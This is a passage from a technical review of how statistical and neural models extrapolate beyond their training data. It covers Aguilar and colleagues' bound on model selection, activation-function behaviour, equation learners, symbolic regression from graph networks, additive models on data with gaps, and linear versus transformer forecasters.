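The fourth step is weaker than it looks because it compares models only with the best model in their own class. Suppose the engineer considers only constant predictions between 40 and 41.4 m. All are almost as good as the best constant, 40.7 m, so the Rashomon ratio is nearly 1. Yet their mean squared error is about 228 m², against 9 m² for the true formula. The evidence that a simple class can compete with a complex one comes from the cross-validation in the third step, and that result can change as more data arrive and overfitting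 shrinks.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that they measured error only by counting right and wrong answers. With a measure that gives large errors much more weight, a single outlier could determine which models are in the set. Rudin also accepts that the effect may be weaker when there is little noise. The argument may therefore apply less to physics data, where instruments can be very precise.

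As a rough measure of noise, Billa and colleagues used how badly the most similar row predicts each outcome. The ranking of regression methods hardly depended on this measure. But a ranking can stay the same even when every gap between methods shrinks, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Predicting children's lives

The gap in accuracy between simple and complex models can be small, as it was in the Fragile Families Challenge. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used a long-running study of American children and their parents that had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. They released the outcomes for half of the families and kept back most of the others for the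 final test.

160 teams submitted predictions, many of them using complex machine learning methods. The best submissions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than the organisers' simple benchmark, a linear or logistic regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and a measure related to the outcome taken when the child was nine. The size of the prediction errors depended mainly on the family and hardly at all on the method.

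With about 2,100 training families and six times as many variables, a flexible model had little chance of finding subtle patterns, so the contest can't rule them out. A researcher who knew the subject picked the benchmark's four inputs, so the benchmark relied on expert knowledge as well as a preference for few terms. A lasso that had to choose among all 12,942 variables might have done worse. The four-input model also kept up largely because the other models predicted poorly too. A social worker could learn little about a particular child from either it or the winning entries.

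## Why do models that fit equally well disagree outside the training range?

When several models score about the same on a held-out test, the choice between them matters little within the range of the data but can matter a great deal outside it. Aguilar and colleagues compared the sine curve with a degree-9 polynomial and calculated that the typical gap between the two is 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π, more than 100,000 times as large. Beyond the data, a model's predictions come from the form it assumes, such as a polynomial or a repeating wave.

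### The odds of choosing correctly

Suppose the engineer wrote down two candidate curves before measuring anything, and one of them is true. She takes n measurements within the range, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the curves over the range.

Her best method is to add up each curve's squared errors and pick the curve with the smaller total. On average, the true curve's total is smaller by nε². Noise makes this difference vary from one set of measurements to the next, with a standard deviation of 2σε√n. The method fails only when the noise reverses the difference, so it picks correctly with probability

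Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the curves coincide within the range, this is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method restricted to in-range measurements, including cross-validation, can promise a higher success rate whichever curve is true.

With 100 measurements, a gap of 0.01 between the models and noise of 0.1, the chance of choosing the correct model is at most about 69%. This limit rises to 84% with 400 measurements and above 99% with 2,500. For noise σ and gap ε, it is 69% when the number of measurements n equals σ²/ε², and it matters little when n is much larger. For the sine and the polynomial, σ²/ε² is about 3,900 if the noise is 0.1, so 100 measurements would give at most a 53% chance of choosing correctly. If the noise were 0.01, the limit would be 79%.

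The engineer's case is easier. Over her range of 30 to 80 km/h, the best straight line differs from the true formula for stopping distance by about 1 m, and her measurements scatter by about 3 m. With 40 measurements, the best method would choose correctly between the two about 86% of the time. With a single measurement at 100 km/h, where they differ by 10 m, it would choose correctly about 95% of the time. At 130 km/h they differ by 30 m, and one measurement would almost always identify the right one.

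A preference for simplicity can't raise the limit, because it adds no information about which curve is true. A learner that always picks the simpler curve is right every time in one case and wrong every time in the other. If the vocabulary includes the sine, a penalty on the number of terms correctly favours the sine, which has one term, over the polynomial, which has five. For stopping distance, a penalty on length wrongly favours the straight line, which has five nodes, over the true formula, which has seven.

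Aguilar and colleagues contrast their result with the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns a learner that considers every possible function. Assuming that the true function is smooth or has few terms gets around that theorem, but it doesn't help here because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth and have few terms. Data from outside the range does help, such as the engineer's single fast measurement.

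### The same data with different assumptions

Aguilar and colleagues gave the same data to several kinds of model and varied the assumptions. The table shows results for 128 noise-free points on a sine curve between −π and π. The error is the average miss as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%.

| Model | Input | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
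|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| SINDy | x | 0.0% | over 9,999% |
| SINDy | sin x and cos x | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The sine and cosine inputs work because they repeat. Each x between π and 3π gives a pair (sin x, cos x) that the training data already covered, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate.

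SINDy's library contained powers of its inputs up to the ninth. Given x, it kept five terms and fitted the training range better than the network did, so anyone choosing by in-range error would have picked it. Outside the range, it was far worse than the network. When the data came from the degree-9 polynomial instead, the same procedure with the same library had an error of 0.0% outside the range. Sparsity therefore did not protect against the wrong terms, and it may have increased the error, since high powers grow so quickly.

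A model trained in advance has built-in assumptions. TimesFM, a forecasting network trained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9%, without any sine or cosine inputs. When its data came from the polynomial instead, it gave much the same continuation, which was 9.5% away from the sine and 99.8% away from the polynomial. It seems to have learned that wave-like series usually keep repeating, which is a sensible bias for electricity demand but not for polynomials.

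The bound doesn't explain these failures. Without noise, 128 points are more than enough to tell the sine from the polynomial, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that several of their experiments fall outside the conditions in which the bound is a real limit. But the network wasn't restricted to those two curves. It could approximate either one within the training range, and lowering its training error didn't favour either curve's continuation outside it.

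In a second experiment, the researchers added noise to 150 points taken between x = 1 and x = 2 from either x² or 4^(x−1). These curves are equal at both ends of the range and close in between, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. The researchers fitted a power law, as a straight line in log y against log x, and an exponential, as a straight line in log y against x. When the data came from x², the power law had an error of 3.2% between x = 2 and x = 10, while the exponential had an error above 9,999%. When the data came from 4^(x−1), the exponential had an error of 12.8% and the power law 99.8%.

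An in-range test would have helped to choose between the two straight lines, since the right one had an error of about 1% and the wrong one about 3%. It would have helped little in choosing between the neural networks, whose in-range errors were all between 1.2% and 1.5%. Even the network that received the right logarithms had an error of 83.3% outside the range when the true relation was x². The relation is a straight line in logarithms, but a network of tanh units levels off outside its training data, so it did not continue the line.

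### Planets far from their stars

The researchers found the same pattern in real measurements. They predicted how long planets outside the solar system take to circle their stars, using each planet's distance from its star, a, and the star's mass, M, from a NASA archive. They trained the models on 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets up to 40 times further out than that limit.

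According to Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M, plus a constant. Linear regression on the logarithms estimated the two weights as 1.493 and −0.493.

| Model | Inputs | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | log a, log M | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Linear regression | log a, log M | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Neural network | log a, log M | 4.4% | 60.9% |
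| Neural network | a, M | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| TabPFN | a, log M | 4.4% | 7,188% |
| SINDy | log a, M | 5.3% | over 9,999% |

SINDy gave both the best result in the table and the worst. Given the logarithms of both distance and mass, it kept two terms, the two in Kepler's law. Given the logarithm of distance but the plain mass, it kept five terms and still fitted the near planets reasonably well. The errors on the near planets were 3.9% and 5.3%, so a modeller judging by those planets would have had little warning of the difference further out.

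Kepler's law is easier to find in these data than it would normally be. Astronomers often use the law to calculate a planet's distance from its period and its star's mass, so many of the distances aren't independent measurements. The researchers also knew the law before they chose the logarithms. The experiment is good evidence that the right form is valuable, but it gives little evidence of how someone would find it for an unfamiliar problem.

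### When part of the form is wrong

Aguilar and colleagues tested what happens when assumptions are only partly right. They invented a relation with four angles as inputs, whose outcome combined the average of the four sines with their product. The networks trained on one full turn of every angle and made predictions for the next turn, where the outcomes repeat exactly. The researchers replaced some of the angles with their sines and cosines and left the others unchanged.

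| Angles replaced by sine and cosine | Typical error on the next turn |
|---|---|
| None | 0.353 |
| One | 0.503 |
| Two | 0.599 |
| Three | 0.535 |
| All four | 0.009 |

Always predicting the average outcome would have given an error of 0.246, and every network except the last did worse. The researchers blame the product in the relation, because leaving one angle in its raw form is enough to spoil it. That explains why partial knowledge didn't help, but it's less clear why it did harm.

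Other mistakes were less damaging. With two angles, the researchers gave the network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error on the next turn was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for the raw angles. Its error in the training range was no higher than with the right frequency, so a test there would not have revealed the mistake.

Even with exactly the right inputs, a network needs enough data. On a larger problem with all six angles in the right form, the network explained none of the variation on the next turn, outside the training range, after training on 729 examples, and 99% after training on 15,625. With 729 examples, it did just as badly within the training range. The right inputs make predicting in a new region equivalent to predicting within the training range, but the network still has to learn to predict there.

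The pattern also appears in models that aren't formulas. The researchers trained an image network to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals. On new samples from the same hospitals, it ranked a tumour above healthy tissue 99.8% of the time. At another hospital, which stains its samples differently, the figure was 75%. Recolouring every image according to a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised it to 98%. Simply rescaling the colours in each image worked just as well (99%), so the improvement came from making the hospitals' images look alike, which didn't require modelling the physics of dyes.

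### How networks continue past their data

A network's behaviour outside its training range depends largely on the activation function in each unit. The ReLU, a common choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the last bend it continues in a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the last bends in a ReLU network's predictions usually lie close to the edge of the training data. They fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond that edge, along paths leading directly away from the origin, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the predictions of an idealised network with two layers and unlimited width approach a straight line along these paths as the distance from the origin grows.

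Suppose a ReLU network matched the engineer's formula perfectly up to 80 km/h and continued in a straight line above that speed. At 130 km/h it would predict 134 m, about 14 m too short.

Xu and colleagues found that a ReLU network extrapolates well when the true relation is linear, provided that the training data cover every direction from the origin. If one input takes only positive values in training, the network can go wrong when that input is negative. Linear regression can recover the relation from positive values alone. Restricting the model to a linear form therefore helps outside the training range here, even though the network can represent the same relation.

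Networks of tanh or sigmoid units level off instead, because the units' S-shaped curves flatten at both ends. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a tanh network approaches a constant far from the origin. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, showed that tanh and sigmoid networks approach their constants exponentially fast beyond the training interval. A sine keeps oscillating, so neither a straight line nor a constant can continue it.

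A sigmoid network's predictions can keep rising beyond the training range before they level off. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3, and all of them fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued in a nearly straight line. The sigmoid network kept rising past 9, the value at the edge, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU that is common in language models, grew in nearly straight lines on both sides. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

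Rocha and colleagues also point out that a ReLU network can extrapolate the absolute value |x| with almost no error if it is trained on both sides of the bend, because |x| consists of two straight pieces. The training data must include every bend, however. A network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function has no basis for predicting the other forty-seven.

Larger networks often behave differently again. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. A classifier's outputs are probabilities, which can't grow without limit, and many large networks also rescale their activations. The networks trained on x² had neither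 bounded outputs nor rescaling. The constant may be the more dangerous failure for users, because they are less likely to suspect an average-looking prediction than an absurd one.

### Building the right form into a network

If the activation function determines how a network extrapolates, a modeller can choose one that suits the problem. Ziyin and colleagues proposed the Snake unit, which computes x + sin²(ax)/a. This function rises overall, with ripples whose frequency depends on a. In their tests, a network of Snake units continued a sine wave at the right frequency but slightly the wrong amplitude. They also proved that a wide enough Snake network can represent any well-behaved periodic function everywhere, not just within a bounded range.

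Training may not find a good network even when one exists. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the experiments and found that training often pushed the frequency to its maximum instead of settling on the right one. Aguilar and colleagues had similar trouble with networks that had to learn the period of a repeating sequence. When they supplied the exact period, the average error on later parts of the sequence was 0.2% or less. When the networks had to learn it, the average errors ranged from 5.5% to nearly 100%, depending on the design and the period.

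Xu and colleagues instead built the right form into the structure of a network. One of their tasks was to find the length of the shortest route through a road map. A standard method goes through the places on the map repeatedly. For each place, it adds the length of each road leading there to the best distance found so far at the road's other end, and keeps the smallest sum. A network that takes the minimum by design only has to learn the addition, which is linear, and it predicted well on maps unlike those in its training data. A network that sums the contributions from neighbouring places has to learn the minimum itself, and it failed on such maps.

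The same held for bodies moving under gravity. A network given masses and positions did badly on new masses and distances, but one given a term from Newton's law did much better. In both problems, the built-in form made little difference within the training range.

Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to use less specific knowledge. They argue that extrapolation has no definite answer unless we prefer simple functions, and they count a function as simpler the fewer bits it takes to write a differential equation it satisfies. The sine is simple by this measure because it satisfies y″ = −y. They combine sub-networks of different depths to allow more varied behaviour. On a sine, this cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.17 to 0.08, and on a quadratic from 0.22 to 0.15. On a tanh curve, which a standard network already continues well, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.008. On electricity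 data, the improvement was about 23% for the shortest forecast and 1% for the longest. These tests are small, but they fit the general pattern that a change that improves some continuations makes others worse.

### Validation just beyond the edge

To choose between candidate forms when the right one is unknown, Aguilar and colleagues also suggest training each on part of the data and scoring it on a strip just past the edge of that part. Candidates whose predictions agree inside the training range, where cross-validation scores them, start to differ in this strip.

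To test this, they used least squares to fit four models to 200 slightly noisy points on the sine curve between −π and 0: sine and cosine terms, a polynomial of degree 7, a polynomial of degree 9, and a straight line. The validation strip had 100 points between 0 and π. Selecting a model using the strip gave the sine and cosine terms in all 300 trials. Cross-validation gave them in 244 trials (81%) and one of the polynomials in the other 56.

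The perfect score depended heavily on the strip being as wide as the training window. When the researchers narrowed the strip, the advantage disappeared.

| Width of the strip, as a share of the training window | Correct choices with 25 points | Correct choices with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 66% | 72% |
| 5.1% | 82% | 90% |
| 10.2% | 94% | 97% |
| 20.4% | 99% | 99% |

A strip narrower than about 5% of the window did worse than cross-validation. The test was also generous in that one of the four candidates was exactly right. If none had been, choosing by the strip could have favoured the candidate that predicted best over a short distance, which may not be the one that predicts best further out.

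The method needs data from outside the training range, and a modeller who has none must hold out some of her training data. The engineer could fit her candidate models to data from 30 to 65 km/h and test them on data from 65 to 80 km/h. That would test only a short extrapolation, and she would have to assume that the model that predicts best there also predicts best at 130 km/h.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which trained models to outline structures in medical images, ran six searches for the best training settings. In five of them, the setting that scored best on in-range validation was slightly worse than the best on at least one test set from a different source. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on combinations of attributes that were absent from the training data. In-range validation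 was usually a better way to pick a model than validation on a held-out combination, but the models it picked still fell short of the best available model by 9.26% in accuracy on average. One unfamiliar combination may be a poor guide to the others, just as a strip at one edge of the data may be a poor guide to what lies beyond the other edge.

Without data from outside the range, only assumptions can fill the gap, and some are weaker than a full formula. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews several, including a method called engression, which assumes that noise acts on the input before the function does. If the cars' true speeds vary around the speeds the engineer records, some runs she records at 80 km/h were at 82, so the spread of their stopping distances carries information about the curve a little beyond her range. For a single input, this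 assumption is enough to identify the curve outside the range. But the engineer would have to know that her scatter arises this way, and much of it comes from damp patches and slow reactions.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) examines which assumptions about the true function make stable extrapolation possible, and how far. It reports that networks trained on scientific problems often predict well much further from their data than existing guarantees imply. Those guarantees add a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions, so they become loose as the test data move away from the training data, even if the network's errors stay small.

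## Which studies find that simpler models predict better outside the training range?

In the sine-wave and exoplanet experiments, the researchers already knew the right formula and could give the models suitable inputs. In other studies, the learner had to find a simple form by itself. Several of these report large gains outside the training range, mostly where a short formula produced the data and the learner could express that formula.

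### Networks built from sines and products

*Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) proposes a network called an equation learner, or EQL. Units in an ordinary network all apply the same function, but in an EQL some take the sine, cosine or sigmoid of their input, some pass it on unchanged, and some multiply two inputs together. Between layers, the network forms weighted sums, as usual. If training sets most of the weights to zero, the remaining ones can be read as a formula.

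Training has three phases.

1. For the first quarter of training there is no penalty. With a penalty from the start, many weights shrink to zero and stay there before they can change sign.
2. Until 95% of the way through, a lasso penalty pushes many weights to zero.
3. For the remaining 5%, the penalty is off, but any weight smaller than 0.001 stays at zero. The other weights recover from the shrinkage, much as they do in the relaxed lasso.

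The researchers trained many networks with different penalties and sizes. They ranked the networks by error on held-out points from the training range and by number of active units, then picked the one with the best combined ranking.

The first experiment used a pendulum. The learner trained on 1,000 slightly noisy examples, with the angle and angular velocity both between −2 and 2, to predict how fast each was changing. One test extended both ranges to ±3, and another to ±4.

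| Model | Error in the training range | Error up to 3 | Error up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQL | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary network | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| Support vector regression | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.18 |

EQL found the pendulum's equations almost exactly. The researchers tried 54 settings for the ordinary network, so poor tuning doesn't explain why it predicted worse. But that network used tanh units, so no setting would have made it continue a sine wave outside the training range.

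On harder formulas, the search sometimes failed. One of them was

y = ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

In nine runs out of ten, EQL learned an approximation to the right formula. Its error in the outermost test was 0.35, only slightly below the ordinary network's 0.40. Without the cosine units, EQL found the right formula every time and the error fell to 0.011.

On another formula, the selection rule led to a model that was simpler than the true formula. The true formula needs six hidden units, but EQL used five, replacing the term x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) with a sum of two waves. The substitute worked well in the tests, which went up to x₂ = 2. But a sum of two waves has a limited height, while the true term's height keeps growing with x₂, so the substitute must fail when x₂ is large enough.

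Martius and Lampert also tested EQL on measured X-ray energies of the chemical elements. They trained on atomic numbers up to 91 and tested on 92 to 100. EQL did about as well as support vector regression and better than the ordinary network. They selected networks by error alone. Selecting for sparsity as well gave only the main law, in which energy grows with the square of the atomic number, without the corrections that heavy elements may need.

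### Adding a missing operation

The equations for a pendulum attached to a cart on a spring include division, which the original EQL could not perform. Slightly outside the training range, EQL's error was 0.062, compared with 0.018 for the ordinary network. Further out, they did about equally badly, with errors of 0.180 for EQL and 0.195 for the network.

In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) added division units. Quotients grow very large as the denominator approaches zero, which disrupts training, so each unit returns a/b only when b is above a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The threshold shrinks during training. At regular intervals, they also sample inputs from outside the data, without their outcomes, and penalise small or negative denominators and implausibly large outputs. The modeller must therefore know roughly which inputs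 the model will have to predict for and how large the outcomes can be.

They tested the new version on the same cart, training with all four inputs between −1 and 1 and testing out to 2. The table gives the median error outside the training range, with the lowest and highest errors from the repeated runs in brackets.

| Model | Error in the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EQL with division | 0.010 | 0.06 (0.04–4.20) |
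| EQL without division | 0.010 | 0.17 (0.16–0.21) |
| Ordinary network | 0.012 | 0.18 (0.18–0.19) |
| Eureqa (evolutionary symbolic regression) | 0.012 | 0.19 (0.15–17.2) |
| Support vector regression | 0.019 | 0.36 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 0.96 outside the training range. When the right operation was available, EQL's typical error was a third of the ordinary network's, but one run in ten failed badly.

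The researchers chose among the trained versions of all these models using 40 measurements taken outside the training range. They also looked for the best way to weigh in-range error, error on those 40 points and sparsity. With the 40 points available, the best weight for sparsity was zero. They suspect that counting units is a misleading measure of simplicity, since a formula with more terms can be mathematically equivalent to a shorter one and easier to find. Without the 40 points, EQL usually failed to pick the right formula for eight randomly generated expressions, and the ordinary network did badly on those expressions with or without the points. So the lasso penalty helped to produce good candidates, but sparsity was a poor criterion for choosing among them.

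The researchers generated the eight expressions with EQL's own architecture, so EQL could represent all of them, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

The last experiment tested whether the learned equations were good enough to control a simulated pole hanging from a cart. To collect training data, the computer pushed the cart at random for 20 seconds at a time, which mostly kept the pole near the bottom. It then had to swing the pole up and balance it, far outside the positions in the training data. At every step, it used the learned equations to simulate 1,000 possible sequences of actions and took the first action of the best one. With one random run for training and another for validation, EQL succeeded in most cases. The ordinary network swung the pole around but never came close to balancing it.

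Researchers have also applied EQL to problems with no known formula. *Estimating Calabi-Yau Hypersurface and Triangulation Counts with Equation Learners* (2018) uses it to estimate the logarithm of the number of triangulations of certain shapes from string theory. EQL extrapolated considerably better than an ordinary network, which predicted an average of 10.75 for the group furthest outside the training range, where the true average was 11.76. The network's typical count was therefore too low by a factor of 2.7.

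### Reading a formula out of a trained network

Searching for a formula becomes impractical when an outcome depends on hundreds of inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, split the problem by training a neural network first and then fitting a formula to each of its parts. If two parts each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for them separately means considering two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations.

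The model is a graph network, which suits systems of interacting objects. For each pair of particles, one small network computes a message of up to 100 numbers. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second small network turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. This structure matches Newtonian mechanics, where forces from different bodies add up.

A lasso penalty on the messages pushes most of the 100 numbers in each one towards zero. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the most active message numbers were almost exact combinations of the true forces with the penalty (R² of 1.000), but not without it (R² of 0.032). Symbolic regression then recovered many of the force laws. For charged particles in two dimensions, however, the penalty gave an R² of only 0.004, while a network restricted to two message numbers reached 0.947.

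The researchers then turned to a problem without a known answer. A dark matter halo is a clump of dark matter, and they wanted to predict how dense a halo's surroundings are from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos. The penalised network's messages carried only one informative number, and symbolic regression gave

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

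where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, and e is a sum over its neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇). Here Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass and r is its distance. The formula has seven constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

To test it outside the training range, they held back the 20% of halos with δ above 1 (more than twice the average density) and repeated the procedure on the rest. They got a formula of the same form.

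| Model | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos and 37% lower on the dense ones. This is some of the best evidence for parsimony outside the training range, because the data were not generated from a short formula of this kind. But the test used one split of one simulation and compared the formula only with the network it came from, whose size the researchers had chosen for accuracy rather than extrapolation. The formula also kept the network's assumption that neighbours' contributions add up, so it is unclear how much of its success came from being short.

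Other researchers have used a similar penalty in networks that solve known differential equations. Such networks tend to overfit the period they trained on and predict later times poorly. In *SPIKE*, Miñoza (2026) requires a learned set of quantities z to follow a linear law, dz/dt = Az, with a lasso penalty on A. Miñoza reports consistently better predictions at later times on problems including fluid flow and the Lorenz system. A version without the lasso penalty also learned sparse matrices, so the improvement may come more from the linear law than from the penalty.

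### When the shortest good fit extrapolates badly

Cranmer and colleagues picked each formula with a rule much like PySR's default, which can do very badly outside the training range. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) ran PySR five times on each of 20 formulas, including polynomials, logarithms and sums of a sine and a square. Only 14% of the formulas PySR picked had an R² above 0.5 outside the training range. The median R² was −2.07, much worse than always predicting the average outcome of the test data.

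The researchers then reselected formulas from the same Pareto fronts, using a selector that infers expected extrapolation behaviour from the data. The acceptable share rose to 34%, so the search had often found a better formula than the one PySR's score selected. The median was still negative (−0.53). All these problems had short true formulas, so the result is a serious reason for caution when extrapolating with the default choice.

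*Complex Equation Learner* uses low error outside the training range as a proxy for having found the true formula. This is reasonable for its tests because the data came from compact formulas, but for most tables of real data, nobody knows whether such a formula exists.

### Real data with a region missing

Billa and colleagues' shifted test compared readable models only with one another. In *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022) compared linear regressions with random forests and neural networks on scientific data. Each regression used a single readable input, built by a random search. On ordinary tests, the regressions' average error was twice that of the complex models. On tasks that required extrapolation, it was only 5% higher, and the regressions beat the complex models on roughly 40% of those tasks.

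In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report a clearer advantage for an additive model over LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted decision trees. Their model sums curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs of inputs.

They took 40 tables with numerical inputs and removed a connected region from the middle of each one, as if the engineer had measured stopping distances only at 30 to 50 km/h and 65 to 80 km/h and had to predict the distances in between. They used an evolutionary search to find difficult regions, moving the boundary until a helper model trained on the remaining data predicted the removed region badly. The helper was a nearest-neighbour model for 28 tables and support vector regression for 12.

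They excluded 18 tables and compared the two models on the other 22. For each model they subtracted R² on an ordinary test from R² in the missing region. On a table of concrete strengths, for example, the additive model fell from 0.934 to 0.750 and LightGBM from 0.909 to 0.478. The additive model's R² fell less on 18 of the 22 tables. The average difference was 0.247, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the tables, gave p = 0.006.

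Two tables, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for 62% of the total difference. Without them, the average difference falls to 0.10. Neither model was useful on laptop prices, where LightGBM's R² was −2.36 and the additive model's was −0.01.

The 18 excluded tables matter more. On 12 of them, both models had a negative R² in the missing region. Leaving these out is defensible, because nobody would use either model there, but it hides how badly each one failed. On two tables of computer activity, LightGBM's R² was about −5.5 on each, while the additive model's was −111 and −232. Including these two would turn the additive model's average advantage of 0.247 into a deficit of about 13.6. Because R² has no lower limit, a few tables can dominate the average, so a count is more informative. The additive model lost less on 24 of all 40 tables, and a fair coin would land heads at least 24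 times in 40 tosses about 13% of the time.

Dimitriadis and colleagues did not tune their own model, so extra tuning doesn't explain its advantage on the 22 tables. The choice of regions may have helped it, though. Its average advantage was 0.31 on the 16 tables where a nearest-neighbour model was used to choose the regions, and 0.07 on the other six. A nearest-neighbour model averages nearby points, and boosted trees predict a constant within each small block of the input space, so a region that is hard for one may be hard for the other.

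The additive model is simpler than LightGBM only in the sense that it can't represent interactions among three or more inputs. It describes each input and each pair with seven terms, including curves at three levels of detail, which makes 252 terms for eight inputs. The researchers also set the weight of the roughness penalty to zero, so the smoothness comes from the shape of the building blocks. The result is therefore evidence for smooth, additive forms in gaps within the data, not for models with few terms, and it doesn't test predictions outside the training range.

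### Linear forecasts against transformers

Martius and Lampert point out that forecasting is usually closer to interpolation than extrapolation, even though the future lies beyond the data, because the forecaster sees recent values and the next ones mostly fall in the same range. A simple forecasting model can therefore predict better than a complex one without having found a law that holds in new conditions.

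In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted each future value as a weighted sum of past values. One version, DLinear, first separates a moving average from the rest of the series and fits weights to each part. They compared these models with five transformers on nine datasets. For five of the datasets, the table compares the models' mean squared error over the next 96 steps with that of FEDformer, the strongest transformer, and of a forecast that repeats the last value.

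| Data | DLinear | FEDformer | Repeat the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Power equipment (hourly readings) | 0.375 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

Repeating the last value predicted exchange rates just as well as DLinear did, which makes DLinear's result there less impressive. The transformers fitted trends in that data that did not continue.

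The linear models in this comparison also used a longer history, the previous 336 steps, while the transformers used their default of 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because their linear models underfit with a short history, while the transformers tended to overfit with a long one. They also report results for a linear model with 96 steps on two datasets. It still beat FEDformer on exchange rates, with an error of 0.084, but was slightly worse on the power equipment data, with an error of 0.400 against FEDformer's 0.376. So part of the linear models' advantage came from the longer history, which the transformers of the time could not use.

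In another test they shuffled the order of the past exchange rates. The transformers' errors hardly changed, while the linear model's rose by 27% on average. The transformers apparently made little use of the order.

A linear model suits repeating data for a mathematical reason. Any sine wave that oscillates around zero satisfies

x(t + 1) = 2 cos(ω) x(t) − x(t − 1)

where ω is how far the wave advances in one step. A weighted sum of the last two values can therefore continue the wave indefinitely, even though the wave isn't linear in time. In *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023), researchers confirmed with theory and experiments that linear forecasters work by learning such periodic patterns. They found that these models generally struggle with series that don't repeat, and with several series that have different periods.

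These models are simple in form but have many weights. Forecasting 720 steps from 336 past values takes 241,920 weights, and DLinear uses twice as many, so few people could read them one by one.

The linear models' lead over transformers was brief. Later in 2022, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* introduced PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in blocks of consecutive values. PatchTST beat DLinear, and on large datasets it did so even when the researchers pretrained it and then fitted only its last layer to the forecasting task.

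### Pretrained forecasters in 2026

The strongest competitors to simple forecasting models are now large networks pretrained on many series, which predict a new series without further training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares models on GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark, and three of these networks each beat every statistical and neural baseline. The test data may have been part of the networks' training data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ruled that out by collecting forecasts before the outcomes existed, on 17 datasets that include weather, traffic and market prices. The pretrained networks also forecast these new data well, although their ranking differed from the one on older benchmarks.

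Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the same problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They compared Google's TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, with classical methods such as automatic ARIMA. ARIMA predicts from a short weighted sum of past values and past errors, and the automatic version penalises extra parameters. Neither TimesFM-3 nor the classical methods predicted better overall.

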